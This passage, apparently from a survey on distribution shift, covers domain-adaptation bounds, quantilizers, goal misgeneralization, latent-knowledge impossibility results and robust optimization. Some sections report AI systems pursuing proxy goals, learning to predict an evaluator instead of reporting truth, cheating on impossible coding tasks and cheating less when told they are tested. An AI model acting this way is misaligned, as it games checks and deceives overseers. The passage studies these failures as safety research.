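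If a model can recognise tests, how much its failure rate can rise in deployment depends on how well it recognises them. Suppose it classifies 20% of test cases and 95% of real cases as real. The cases it classifies as real are then 4.75 times as common in deployment as in the test, so its failure rate can be at most 4.75 times as high, provided the cases are otherwise alike. If it classified every case correctly, the test would contain no cases it classifies as real, and passing any number of trials would put no limit on its failure rate in deployment.

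People rarely know M. Almost every long prompt to a language model is unique, so testers have to group prompts into kinds and compare how common each kind is. The bound then fails if the mix of prompts within a kind also changes. The bound also requires the loss in each situation to stay the same, which it doesn't if the right answer changes. Designers who can put a limit on M can train a method for the worst distribution within that limit, a form of robust optimization.

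### A bound for learners

The M-fold bound gives no help with entirely new inputs, yet a spam filter trained on some people's mail often works for a new user whose messages are all different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, explain when this should work. For every classifier h in a chosen family H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here S is the source domain (the existing users' mail), T is the target domain (the new user's mail), and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates in each domain. The source error ε_S(h) is the part that ordinary training reduces.

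The divergence term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the source and target inputs differ, using disagreements between classifiers in H. Each pair of classifiers disagrees at some rate on source mail and at some rate on target mail, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. A change in the mail that doesn't affect these rates adds nothing to the term. We can estimate the divergence from unlabelled messages alone, because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing which classifier is right.

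The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can reach. If it is high, no filter in the family works for both groups, perhaps because the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marks as spam. Estimating λ requires labels from the new user.

Suppose the filter misjudges 2% of the existing users' mail. The pair of filters whose disagreement rate differs most between the two groups disagrees on 1% of the existing users' mail and 6% of the new user's, so ½ d is 5%. The filter with the lowest combined error misjudges 1% of the existing users' mail and 2% of the new user's, so λ is 3%. The original filter's error rate on the new user's mail is then at most 2 + 5 + 3 = 10%.

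The proof has three steps. First, h's error rate on the new mail is at most the best joint filter's error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree. Second, that disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than on the old mail. Third, on the old mail, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound. This term alone is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence, even for a simple family with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled messages from each domain. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what adaptation depends on than for predicting error rates.

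### Why neither condition can be dropped

Covariate shift is the common assumption that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right label for any given input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that this assumption can't replace either a small divergence or a small λ. If either is missing, then for every learner without labels from the target domain there is a problem on which, with probability at least one half, its error rate is at least 50%.

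An example with the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as inputs shows why λ has to be small. The learner gets odd numbers, all labelled 0, and has to label the even ones. Classifiers in the family give one label below a cut-off and another above it, so two of them disagree on a range of numbers. Every range contains nearly the same share of the odd numbers as of the even ones, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no number occurs in both domains. But the correct labels for the even numbers could be all 0 or all 1, and the learner's data are the same in both cases. Whatever labels it chooses, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

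A large divergence is a problem even if λ is small. A popular remedy is to re-weight the training data so that examples resembling the new inputs count for more. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier labels inputs 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of the training inputs but labels every new input 0. Re-weighting moves the cut-off to 1 and labels every new input 1. If the new inputs' true label is 1, re-weighting gets them all right and ordinary training gets them all wrong. If it is 0, the reverse is true, and the learner can't determine which case holds.

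Both constructions depend on the learner having no labels from the new domain, and a single label would be enough to resolve either one. Real problems need more, but even a small labelled sample from deployment can help a lot. In the paper on different domains, Ben-David and colleagues train on a weighted combination of target and source errors. With equal weights, the combined error in the spam example differs from the new user's error by at most 4 points, half the 8-point sum of the divergence and λ. Putting too much weight on a few labelled messages would make the result noisy, so the best weight depends on the sizes of both samples and on the divergence.

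### Quantilizers

A designer can limit M in advance rather than estimate it after a shift. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, and ranks them by how good they appear. It then picks at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the main results. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so 1/q plays the role of M. If some actions cause losses that the ranking misses, the expected value of those losses is at most 1/q times its value under the trusted distribution.

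Suppose an AI system chooses trading strategies by estimated profit, and the estimate ignores the chance of crashing the market. Suppose also that one in a million of the strategies human traders use would cause a crash costing $1 billion, so a strategy picked at random from them has an expected hidden cost of $1,000. If a crash-causing strategy had the highest estimated profit, a system that maximized that estimate would choose it every time. The table uses invented profits to compare three quantilizers.

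| Fraction q | Average estimated profit | Highest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the traders) | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $90,000 | $100,000 | −$10,000 |

The best guarantee comes from the top 10%, because a stricter selection adds more possible harm than profit. Taylor also proved that no strategy has a better guarantee among those that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. If an agent raises one action's probability far more than that, all the hidden harm might come from that action.

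The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, where Taylor worked, says that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify this distribution and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in probability multiply across steps. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but the agent can then improve much less on the trusted plans.

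The limit also applies to good actions. If people would find an excellent solution once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 1% finds it at most once in 10 million tries. This limit may be acceptable for tasks that only require doing somewhat better than a person, but it rules out most of the discoveries people might want a very capable system to make.

Carey points out a less obvious condition, which is that the hidden effects must not include large benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm. The average is zero, so the trusted distribution looks safe, but the top half by estimated value could consist entirely of the harmful actions. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer with q below 100% has no guarantee, whereas plain imitation still does.

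In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from human play in three simple games, with a reward that only roughly matched the real aim. In one game, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a system trained to maximize this reward fell over. Quantilizers achieved better true scores than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 1% did substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three in which the hidden effects satisfied the condition for the guarantee. Even there, the theorem didn't strictly apply, because the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers. In a comment on a newsletter by the research group Forethought, one of the newsletter's writers still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open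 problem.

### Probable environment hacking

The shifts discussed so far change the situations a system actually meets. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an extreme case in which the system's inputs stay the same and only its beliefs about where they come from change. The AI system in this case has a goal that refers to the causes of what it observes. For example, it might try to do what its programmers want, where "its programmers" means whoever is causing the typing it detects.

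A superintelligence far away could run a million simulated copies of this system, each unable to tell whether it is a copy. If the system knows this and considers itself equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, it concludes that it is almost certainly in a simulation. The superintelligence controls the simulations, so it decides who the system's "programmers" most probably are and what they want. The harm comes from the system's own reasoning about what the superintelligence would do, so it can happen without any signal reaching Earth.

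The argument rests on three explicit assumptions. First, the system reasons about the causes of its observations in a suitable way. Second, induced beliefs about its environment can redirect its goals. Third, the system expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use a logical decision theory. Such a theory lets an agent treat its choice as linked to other minds' predictions of that choice, which gives the superintelligence a reason to run the copies.

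The argument also depends on how the system counts copies. Suppose it gives a probability of one in 1,000 that a superintelligence is running a million copies of it. The expected number of copies is then 1,000 for each original. If the system weights every possible observer equally, its probability of being a copy is 99.9%. If it instead keeps each hypothesis's original probability and divides that among the hypothesis's observers, its probability of being a copy is about 0.1%.

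Paul Christiano, who had raised the problem in a security context, considers the equal weighting a serious failure of learning. A system that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should learn to stop. Yudkowsky replies that the belief might not be an error. Simulating an early AI system would take very few of a superintelligence's resources, so the million copies could really exist, and a process that removes only false beliefs would leave this one in place. Christiano's remedy works if the copies' experiences soon diverge from the original's, but it fails if the superintelligence keeps the simulations realistic until the moment that matters, because a copy would then also observe a hundred uneventful days.

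Nobody has observed anything like this, and each assumption is open to doubt. Yudkowsky suggests keeping AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences, which Christiano considers futile for sophisticated systems. Yudkowsky also proposes that a system's beliefs about its environment should never be enough to cause a catastrophe without a check on something the system senses directly. For example, people on Earth can press a physical switch whether or not the system believes they are its real programmers.

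## When a learned goal fits only the training situations

When conditions change after training, an agent may no longer know what to do, or it may stay competent and do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed between runs. In training, a second player always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead brought in a second player that took a wrong route, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and repeatedly collected penalties, although it could observe them. Doing nothing would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse.

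The second failure is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent could handle new obstacles because the obstacles had varied a lot in training, but the position of the coin had never varied. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

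The agents in both experiments were primitive by the standards of 2026, but they showed that a correct reward isn't enough to ensure that an agent learns the intended goal, since neither agent ever earned points for following another player or running to the right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats goal misgeneralization separately from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect version of the goal they intend. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

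Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation can achieve the intended goal, or can quickly learn to, but behaves as if it were pursuing a different one. The definition concerns behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to search for plans as a mesa-optimizer does.

### Distinguishing situations

"Run to the right" is a proxy goal in CoinRun because it leads to the same behaviour as "get the coin" in most training situations but not in all situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse when training can produce an agent that pursues such a goal. In their main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

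Each run scores between 0 and 1 under the intended goal. A maze is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one. It is C-distinguishing if at least one best way of pursuing the proxy goal scores more than C below the maximum under the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because the mouse can go straight to the corner without eating. An exception is a maze where the cheese lies on the only path to the corner.

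Training can discourage a proxy goal only in situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior. The proxy goal is dangerous when such situations are rare in training but common in deployment.

### Why average-case training can settle on the proxy

Training rarely finds the best possible agent, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may stop at any agent whose average score is within a tolerance ε of the maximum. Their first theorem covers the average-case objective. If α is at most ε, at least one agent within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and its average score there under the intended goal is more than βC below the maximum.

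The proof constructs this agent by having it pursue the proxy goal everywhere. The agent loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most one point in each distinguishing one, so its average shortfall in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the situations.

For example, suppose that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and that a mouse heading for the corner scores 0.8 below the maximum in each of them. Its average shortfall in training is 0.008, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, so training may well stop there. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing, the average shortfall rises to 0.72.

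In this example, the mouse's shortfall would exceed the tolerance only if more than 1.25% of the training mazes distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. Better optimization (a smaller ε) would lower that threshold. But the theorem shows only that training can end with the proxy goal. The likelihood of that outcome depends on the agent's inductive bias, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring rewards more often.

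### Why minimax regret rules it out

The second theorem uses the minimax-regret objective, which measures an agent's largest regret instead of its average score. Any agent within ε of the best possible result on this objective has an average deployment score within ε of the maximum, for any α and β.

The proof doesn't use the proxy goal. The agent can observe which maze it is in, so a single policy could do the best thing in every maze and have no regret anywhere. An agent that meets this standard to within a tolerance ε has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0.8 in some mazes, so it fails for any ε below 0.8, even if only one training maze in a billion is distinguishing.

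The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't observe everything relevant about its situation, because some regret is then unavoidable and the bound has to allow for it. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how much regret the search for high-regret mazes misses.

The worst-case objective doesn't give the same protection, because it can't rank the agents if the cheese is walled off in some mazes.

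### Three maze environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested both objectives on randomly generated mazes.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Most training mazes | Deployment mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
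| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third environment, collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when they outnumber the chests.

They used domain randomization for the average-case objective. This standard method trains on fresh mazes drawn from a fixed mixture. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no distinguishing mazes and with only distinguishing mazes. Domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. These agents still did well in ordinary mazes, and in distinguishing mazes they scored highly on the proxy goal. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the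 dish environment.

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun falls within this range, so no single percentage seems to be safe in every environment. In the corner environment, some agents found the cheese in only some positions, and the share of positions they could handle grew with α.

They used two methods for minimax regret, both of which have an automated adversary choose the training mazes. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, samples mazes from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the highest-regret mazes for training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the mazes it has kept. If the agent ignores the cheese, it has high regret in mazes where the cheese is outside the corner, so the adversary selects more of those mazes until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

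In the corner environment, every version of these methods produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the underlying mixture was distinguishing, and some did so with less. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regrets, which a separate algorithm computed by solving each maze. It was highly robust in all three environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

### Where regret-based training failed

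A developer usually can't compute the best achievable score exactly, so the practical version estimated regret as the highest score the agent had ever reached in a maze minus its current average. Suppose an agent busy collecting keys has never opened more than one chest in a maze with three, and still opens one each time. Its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more chests, so the adversary has no reason to keep that maze. In the keys environment, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The poor estimates hurt the simpler regret-based method less.

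The simpler method also can't help if the mixture contains no distinguishing mazes, because it can only repeat mazes the mixture has already produced. The main version of ACCEL had the same limitation, because its changes never turned a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could do this, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the mixture contained no distinguishing mazes.

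So developers don't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but they need a way of generating situations that is broad enough to include distinguishing ones, and a reward that is correct in those situations. The second requirement is a strong assumption, because distinguishing situations are often unusual and developers may not have thought about them when they wrote the reward. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary that looks for high regret could give the agent more training on the mistake.

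Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic that the approach will improve with AI capabilities, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing rare situations with high regret. That seems plausible for mazes and other tasks with a reliable score, but a more capable adversary doesn't help on tasks where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

### Goals that behaviour in training cannot separate

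If no training situation distinguishes between two goals, good behaviour in training is equally good evidence for either. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes this with a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. For CoinRun, the paper includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in this set.

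A very large number of goals can fit the same training behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had to check whether their agent was running to the right or looking for the tall wall at the end of the level, and further tests favoured running to the right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in a mouse that chases cheese. The mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For safety, we need to tell such goals apart only if they lead to importantly different behaviour in some situation the agent might meet.

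Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the general problem goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose the first goal is the intended one, and pursuing the second on some other distribution leads to very bad results by the standard of the first. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method might produce any of the agents that are fully capable in training, then it might produce one that pursues the second goal on that other distribution. More correct feedback in training doesn't change this, because an agent pursuing either goal receives the same feedback.

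The main application is honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's labels, and every label in the training data is right. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These give different answers only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer can't supply correct labels for that code. A model that predicts the engineer's answer would approve the code even if it could detect the bugs.

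Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the engineer wrongly approves 2% of the training examples in a predictable way, a model that reports the truth agrees with 98% of the labels, while one that predicts the engineer can agree with all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn, every fully capable model learns to simulate the evaluator. Removing all the mistakes from the training data only brings back the original ambiguity, because both models can then agree with every label.

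Minimax regret doesn't solve this problem either. The adversary could generate code with subtle bugs, but someone would have to score the model's answers. If the engineer scores them, a model that predicts the engineer's scores has zero regret.

The theorem leaves some ways to avoid the problem. It applies to methods that don't favour any of the agents that are fully capable in training, and real training favours some of them because of its inductive bias. Developers could also look beyond a network's behaviour to how it computes its answers. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways. They conclude that standard tests aren't enough to establish safety, and that researchers need to understand how training data shape a network's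 internal structure.

### What decides between matching goals

Several goals can fit the training data equally well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used small mazes to study which one an agent is likely to learn. They trained each agent to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. In that example, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" lead to the same object throughout training, but to different objects in a maze with a red ring and a black cross.

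Brown and Young tested 108 agents, some with one stage of training and others with a second stage that used a different object. They put the agents in mazes with every possible pair from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that a larger difference between two scores made the choice more predictable. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would reach first more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

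Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in a similar test. Their agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it isn't safe to assume that a preference for shape over colour in one experiment will hold in another.

Training history also had a large effect on the agents' preferences. After the second stage, agents were still somewhat attracted to features of their first object, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the second object's other feature. Swapping the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with clearly different preferences.

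Brown and Young also built a model with a few adjustable numbers that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and it worked for types of training history they hadn't used to fit it. The choice among matching goals is therefore partly predictable. Doing the same for a large language model would be much harder. Developers train these models in several stages, some meant to shape the model's values, but nobody has a short list of features that describes everything such a model might value.

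### Do values extend as far as capabilities?

Whether goal misgeneralization is a serious danger for advanced AI depends on whether good values carry over to new situations about as well as capabilities do. *A central AI alignment problem* claims that they don't, and treats this gap as one of the main technical challenges of alignment.

The best argument for this claim is that experience gives an agent reason to correct its mistakes about facts but not its mistakes about goals. A delivery robot with a wrong map will run into a wall, so it has a reason to fix the map whatever it is delivering. A CoinRun agent that reaches the end of the level has no such reason to reconsider its goal, because it has achieved it. The agent that followed the wrong player kept doing so even though it could observe its penalties. A smarter agent would notice more of its mistakes, but it would judge them by the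 goal it already had. Only people who can recognise that the goal is wrong would have a reason to correct it, and they may not be present or may not notice.

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The reward models that score a language model's answers are often small additions to a much larger network, which suggests that judging takes little extra learning. Human values also come up constantly in the text that language models learn from. A system that isn't sure whether something is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, whereas acting effectively under uncertainty is much harder.

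These are good reasons to expect capable models to know what people want, but weaker reasons to expect them to act on that knowledge. In goal misgeneralization, an agent may know that its proxy differs from the intended goal and still pursue the proxy. The essay partly acknowledges this, saying that it isn't fully clear how to give an agent values in the first place. It also warns that an agent trained hard against a reward model could find cases that the reward model misjudges, which would be an example of extremal Goodhart.

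Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, argued in late 2025 that the evidence from language models is more encouraging than pessimists allow. Fairly simple training has produced models that behave well in many situations outside their training data. Anyone who counts each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases where nothing went wrong. Language models also learn concepts such as honesty early, from human text, so later training can build on them. Evolution could not build on a concept of genetic fitness in the same way, because our ancestors didn't have one.

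Carlsmith also thinks the standard for success is lower than pessimists suggest. A system running the world without supervision might need almost exactly the right values, but one that follows instructions only needs to refuse to deceive people or seize power in the situations it meets. It might do this reliably for strange reasons, just as an image classifier can be useful even though it sometimes makes mistakes no person would make. But Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems smarter than people, partly because strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

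*Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* goes further and argues that getting models to try to do what people want is already basically working.

### Evidence from recent models

The most direct evidence that good behaviour can spread comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. A comparison model got the same amount of training, all of it the usual kind. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

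These conversations covered twelve subjects, so some of the gains might have come from overlap with the evaluations. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with conversations about health only. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. One of these tests whether a model cheats when given impossible coding tasks. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating, so the model improved a lot but still cheated often.

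The difference came from the reward rather than the choice of conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

They also trained models to give bad medical advice. This lowered the score on a set of alignment questions by 0.46 in a model that had not yet had any of the reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 in the model with the beneficial training. The second model had also received far more reinforcement learning of every kind, so the beneficial conversations may not be the reason for the smaller drop.

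Bad behaviour can also spread beyond the training topics. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, led models to deceive people or give harmful advice in unrelated areas. So the pessimists' claim is wrong if it means that a model's learned values will always stay within the training topics. The remaining question is whether the values that extend far beyond those topics are the intended ones.

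The 53 evaluations can't fully answer that question, because each one scores the model's behaviour. A model that has learned to do what a careful grader would approve of could score as well as one that is honest for its own sake. These two goals lead to different behaviour when no grader can tell what the model has done. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes this point about current models in general. People can still check what the models do by reading the records, so we have little experience of situations in which they can't.

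There is also some evidence that good behaviour depends on signs of being watched. One tentative finding is that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when told it is in a benchmark. A model could have other reasons for this, but we would expect such a difference from a model that had partly learned to satisfy evaluators.

On balance, the evidence supports the optimists about situations that people can check, but there is much less evidence about those they can't. Researchers could learn more without waiting for superhuman systems by training a model with feedback from a deliberately weak evaluator, then testing it on questions that the evaluator gets wrong but the researchers can answer. If the model gave the evaluator's wrong answers, it would have learned the proxy goal, and unlike in deployment, the researchers would know it. Friedl and colleagues call for more experiments on this kind of step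 from easy questions to hard ones.

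## Designing for situations outside the forecast

Designers cannot list every situation in which a method will be used, but they can choose how much a wrong forecast affects its performance. They can design for the worst distribution close to the expected one, or follow the forecast and limit the loss if it is wrong. They can also make the method rely only on relationships that stay the same when situations change. Each approach either gives up some performance in the expected environment or requires knowledge that designers may not have.

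### The worst distribution nearby

Distributionally robust optimization assumes that the deployment distribution Q lies within some distance ε of the expected distribution P. It chooses the method h that does best under the worst such distribution:

maximise over h: the minimum of V(h; Q) over all Q with d(Q, P) ≤ ε

Here d measures how different two distributions are. If the radius ε is zero, this is the average-case objective. If ε is unlimited, it becomes the worst-case objective, because Q could then consist entirely of the method's worst situation.

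The earlier shortcut errs in 1% of common situations and in every rare one, while the general method errs in 5% of all situations. If the designer expects 1% of cases to be rare and measures distance from the forecast by the change in that share, a radius of two percentage points allows up to 3% of cases to be rare. The shortcut would then err in at most 4.0% of cases, so it is still better. With a radius of five points, it could err in up to 6.9% of cases, so the general method is better. If the forecast turns out to be right, a designer who chose the general method has errors in 5% of cases instead of 2%.

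The way of measuring distance matters too. If the designer assumes only that no individual case becomes more than 50 times as likely, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the 2% of cases where the method does worst. Errors make up all or nearly all of that 2% for both methods, so the objective hardly separates them. If the limit instead applies to rare situations as a group, those situations can make up half of all cases. The shortcut then errs in up to 50.5% of cases and the general method still in 5%.

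### Packing rules written by a language model

*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to heuristics written by a language model. Its main test is online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time. A rule must put each item in an open bin with enough room or start a new bin, and it can't move the item later. Waste is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower limit, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of one bin. The classical Best Fit rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

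In EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), an earlier system, a language model writes short programs that score the open bins for each new item. EoH tests the programs on a fixed set of instances, keeps the best ones and has the model modify or combine them. RAISE does the same in its outer loop, but every five rounds an inner loop searches for an instance on which the current best program does badly. The inner loop needs no language model and describes each candidate instance by 18 numbers that specify a mix of nine basic patterns of item sizes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks.

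The radius ε limits how far a candidate's item sizes may be, on average, from those of the nearest training instance. If a candidate falls outside this radius, the program moves it back to the boundary. The worst instance it finds joins the training set, and RAISE rescores all its current rules on the larger set.

Both systems started from the same five training instances, whose item sizes came from a Weibull distribution. Liu and colleagues then tested the rules on five other distributions. The table shows the percentage waste for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. ReEvo is another system that tunes rules on the original instances, and EoH-S is a version of EoH trained on 128 varied instances.

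| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| EoH-S | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 3.81 | 4.23 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
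| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.79 | 3.40 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 2.02 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.67 | 2.76 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 2.80 | 1.93 |

The EoH rule wasted more than twice as much on average as Best Fit, which uses no training data. With uniformly distributed sizes, 5,000 items fill at least about 2,500 bins. EoH used about 130 bins more than that, and Best Fit used 43 more. But the tuned rules were better on the lognormal distribution, where ReEvo wasted less than half as much as Best Fit. RAISE with ε = 0.002 wasted 1.25% there, compared with 0.71% for ReEvo, so its protection against other distributions increased its waste on this one.

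RAISE's lead over Best Fit is less secure than its lead over EoH. With ε = 0.002, it did slightly worse than Best Fit on three of the five distributions but had the better average because of its results on the other two. With ε = 0.005, it did worse on average. A larger radius did not consistently help, though some of the variation may be luck because the search is partly random. A designer also has to choose the radius before knowing the deployment distribution, without test results to show which one is best. Over all 12 combinations of instance size and bin capacity, the rule with ε = 0.002 wasted 1.95% on average, compared with 2.10% for Best Fit.

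Some limit on the search seems necessary. If every item is slightly larger than half a bin, no two items fit together and every rule wastes almost 100%, so an unrestricted adversary could pick instances that are useless for improving the rules. When Liu and colleagues left out the step that moves instances back to the boundary, average waste rose to 5.96%, above the 3.60% they got with no adversary. However, a version that dropped only the distance check wasted 2.01%, almost as little as the full system, so it isn't clear which part of the limit matters.

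RAISE also departs from the formula by scoring rules on their average performance over the growing set of instances, because scoring by the worst instance made the search unstable. It therefore has no guarantee, even within the radius. The rule it found for bin packing still has features that should carry over to other distributions. It measures how well an item fits relative to the space left in a bin, and it favors fuller bins, which is the idea behind Best Fit.

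Searching for hard instances added little cost. A run tested rules on instances about 17,900 times, compared with 5,000 for EoH, but the language model cost about $1.80 in both cases. The search would be far more expensive if each test required running a robot or asking an expert.

Tuned rules don't always fail so badly after a shift. In a job-scheduling test with 20 machines, EoH's schedules averaged 1.254 times the theoretical minimum and RAISE's averaged 1.239 times, compared with 1.396 times for the best classical rule. In vehicle routing, EoH and RAISE differed even less, and EoH was slightly ahead with 15 vehicles.

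### Following a forecast with limited losses

A robust method may be too cautious if the forecast is usually good. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) notes that algorithms with worst-case guarantees often do poorly on average, while learned ones have no guarantee when the distribution shifts. Algorithms with predictions try to combine the two approaches. They are judged by the ratio of their cost to the lowest cost possible in hindsight. An algorithm's consistency is the highest this ratio can be when the forecast is right, and its robustness is the highest it can be under any forecast.

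*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) uses the ski-rental problem as its main example. Renting skis costs 1 unit a day and buying them costs b units. The skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who did know would buy on the first day if the season lasted at least b days, and otherwise rent throughout.

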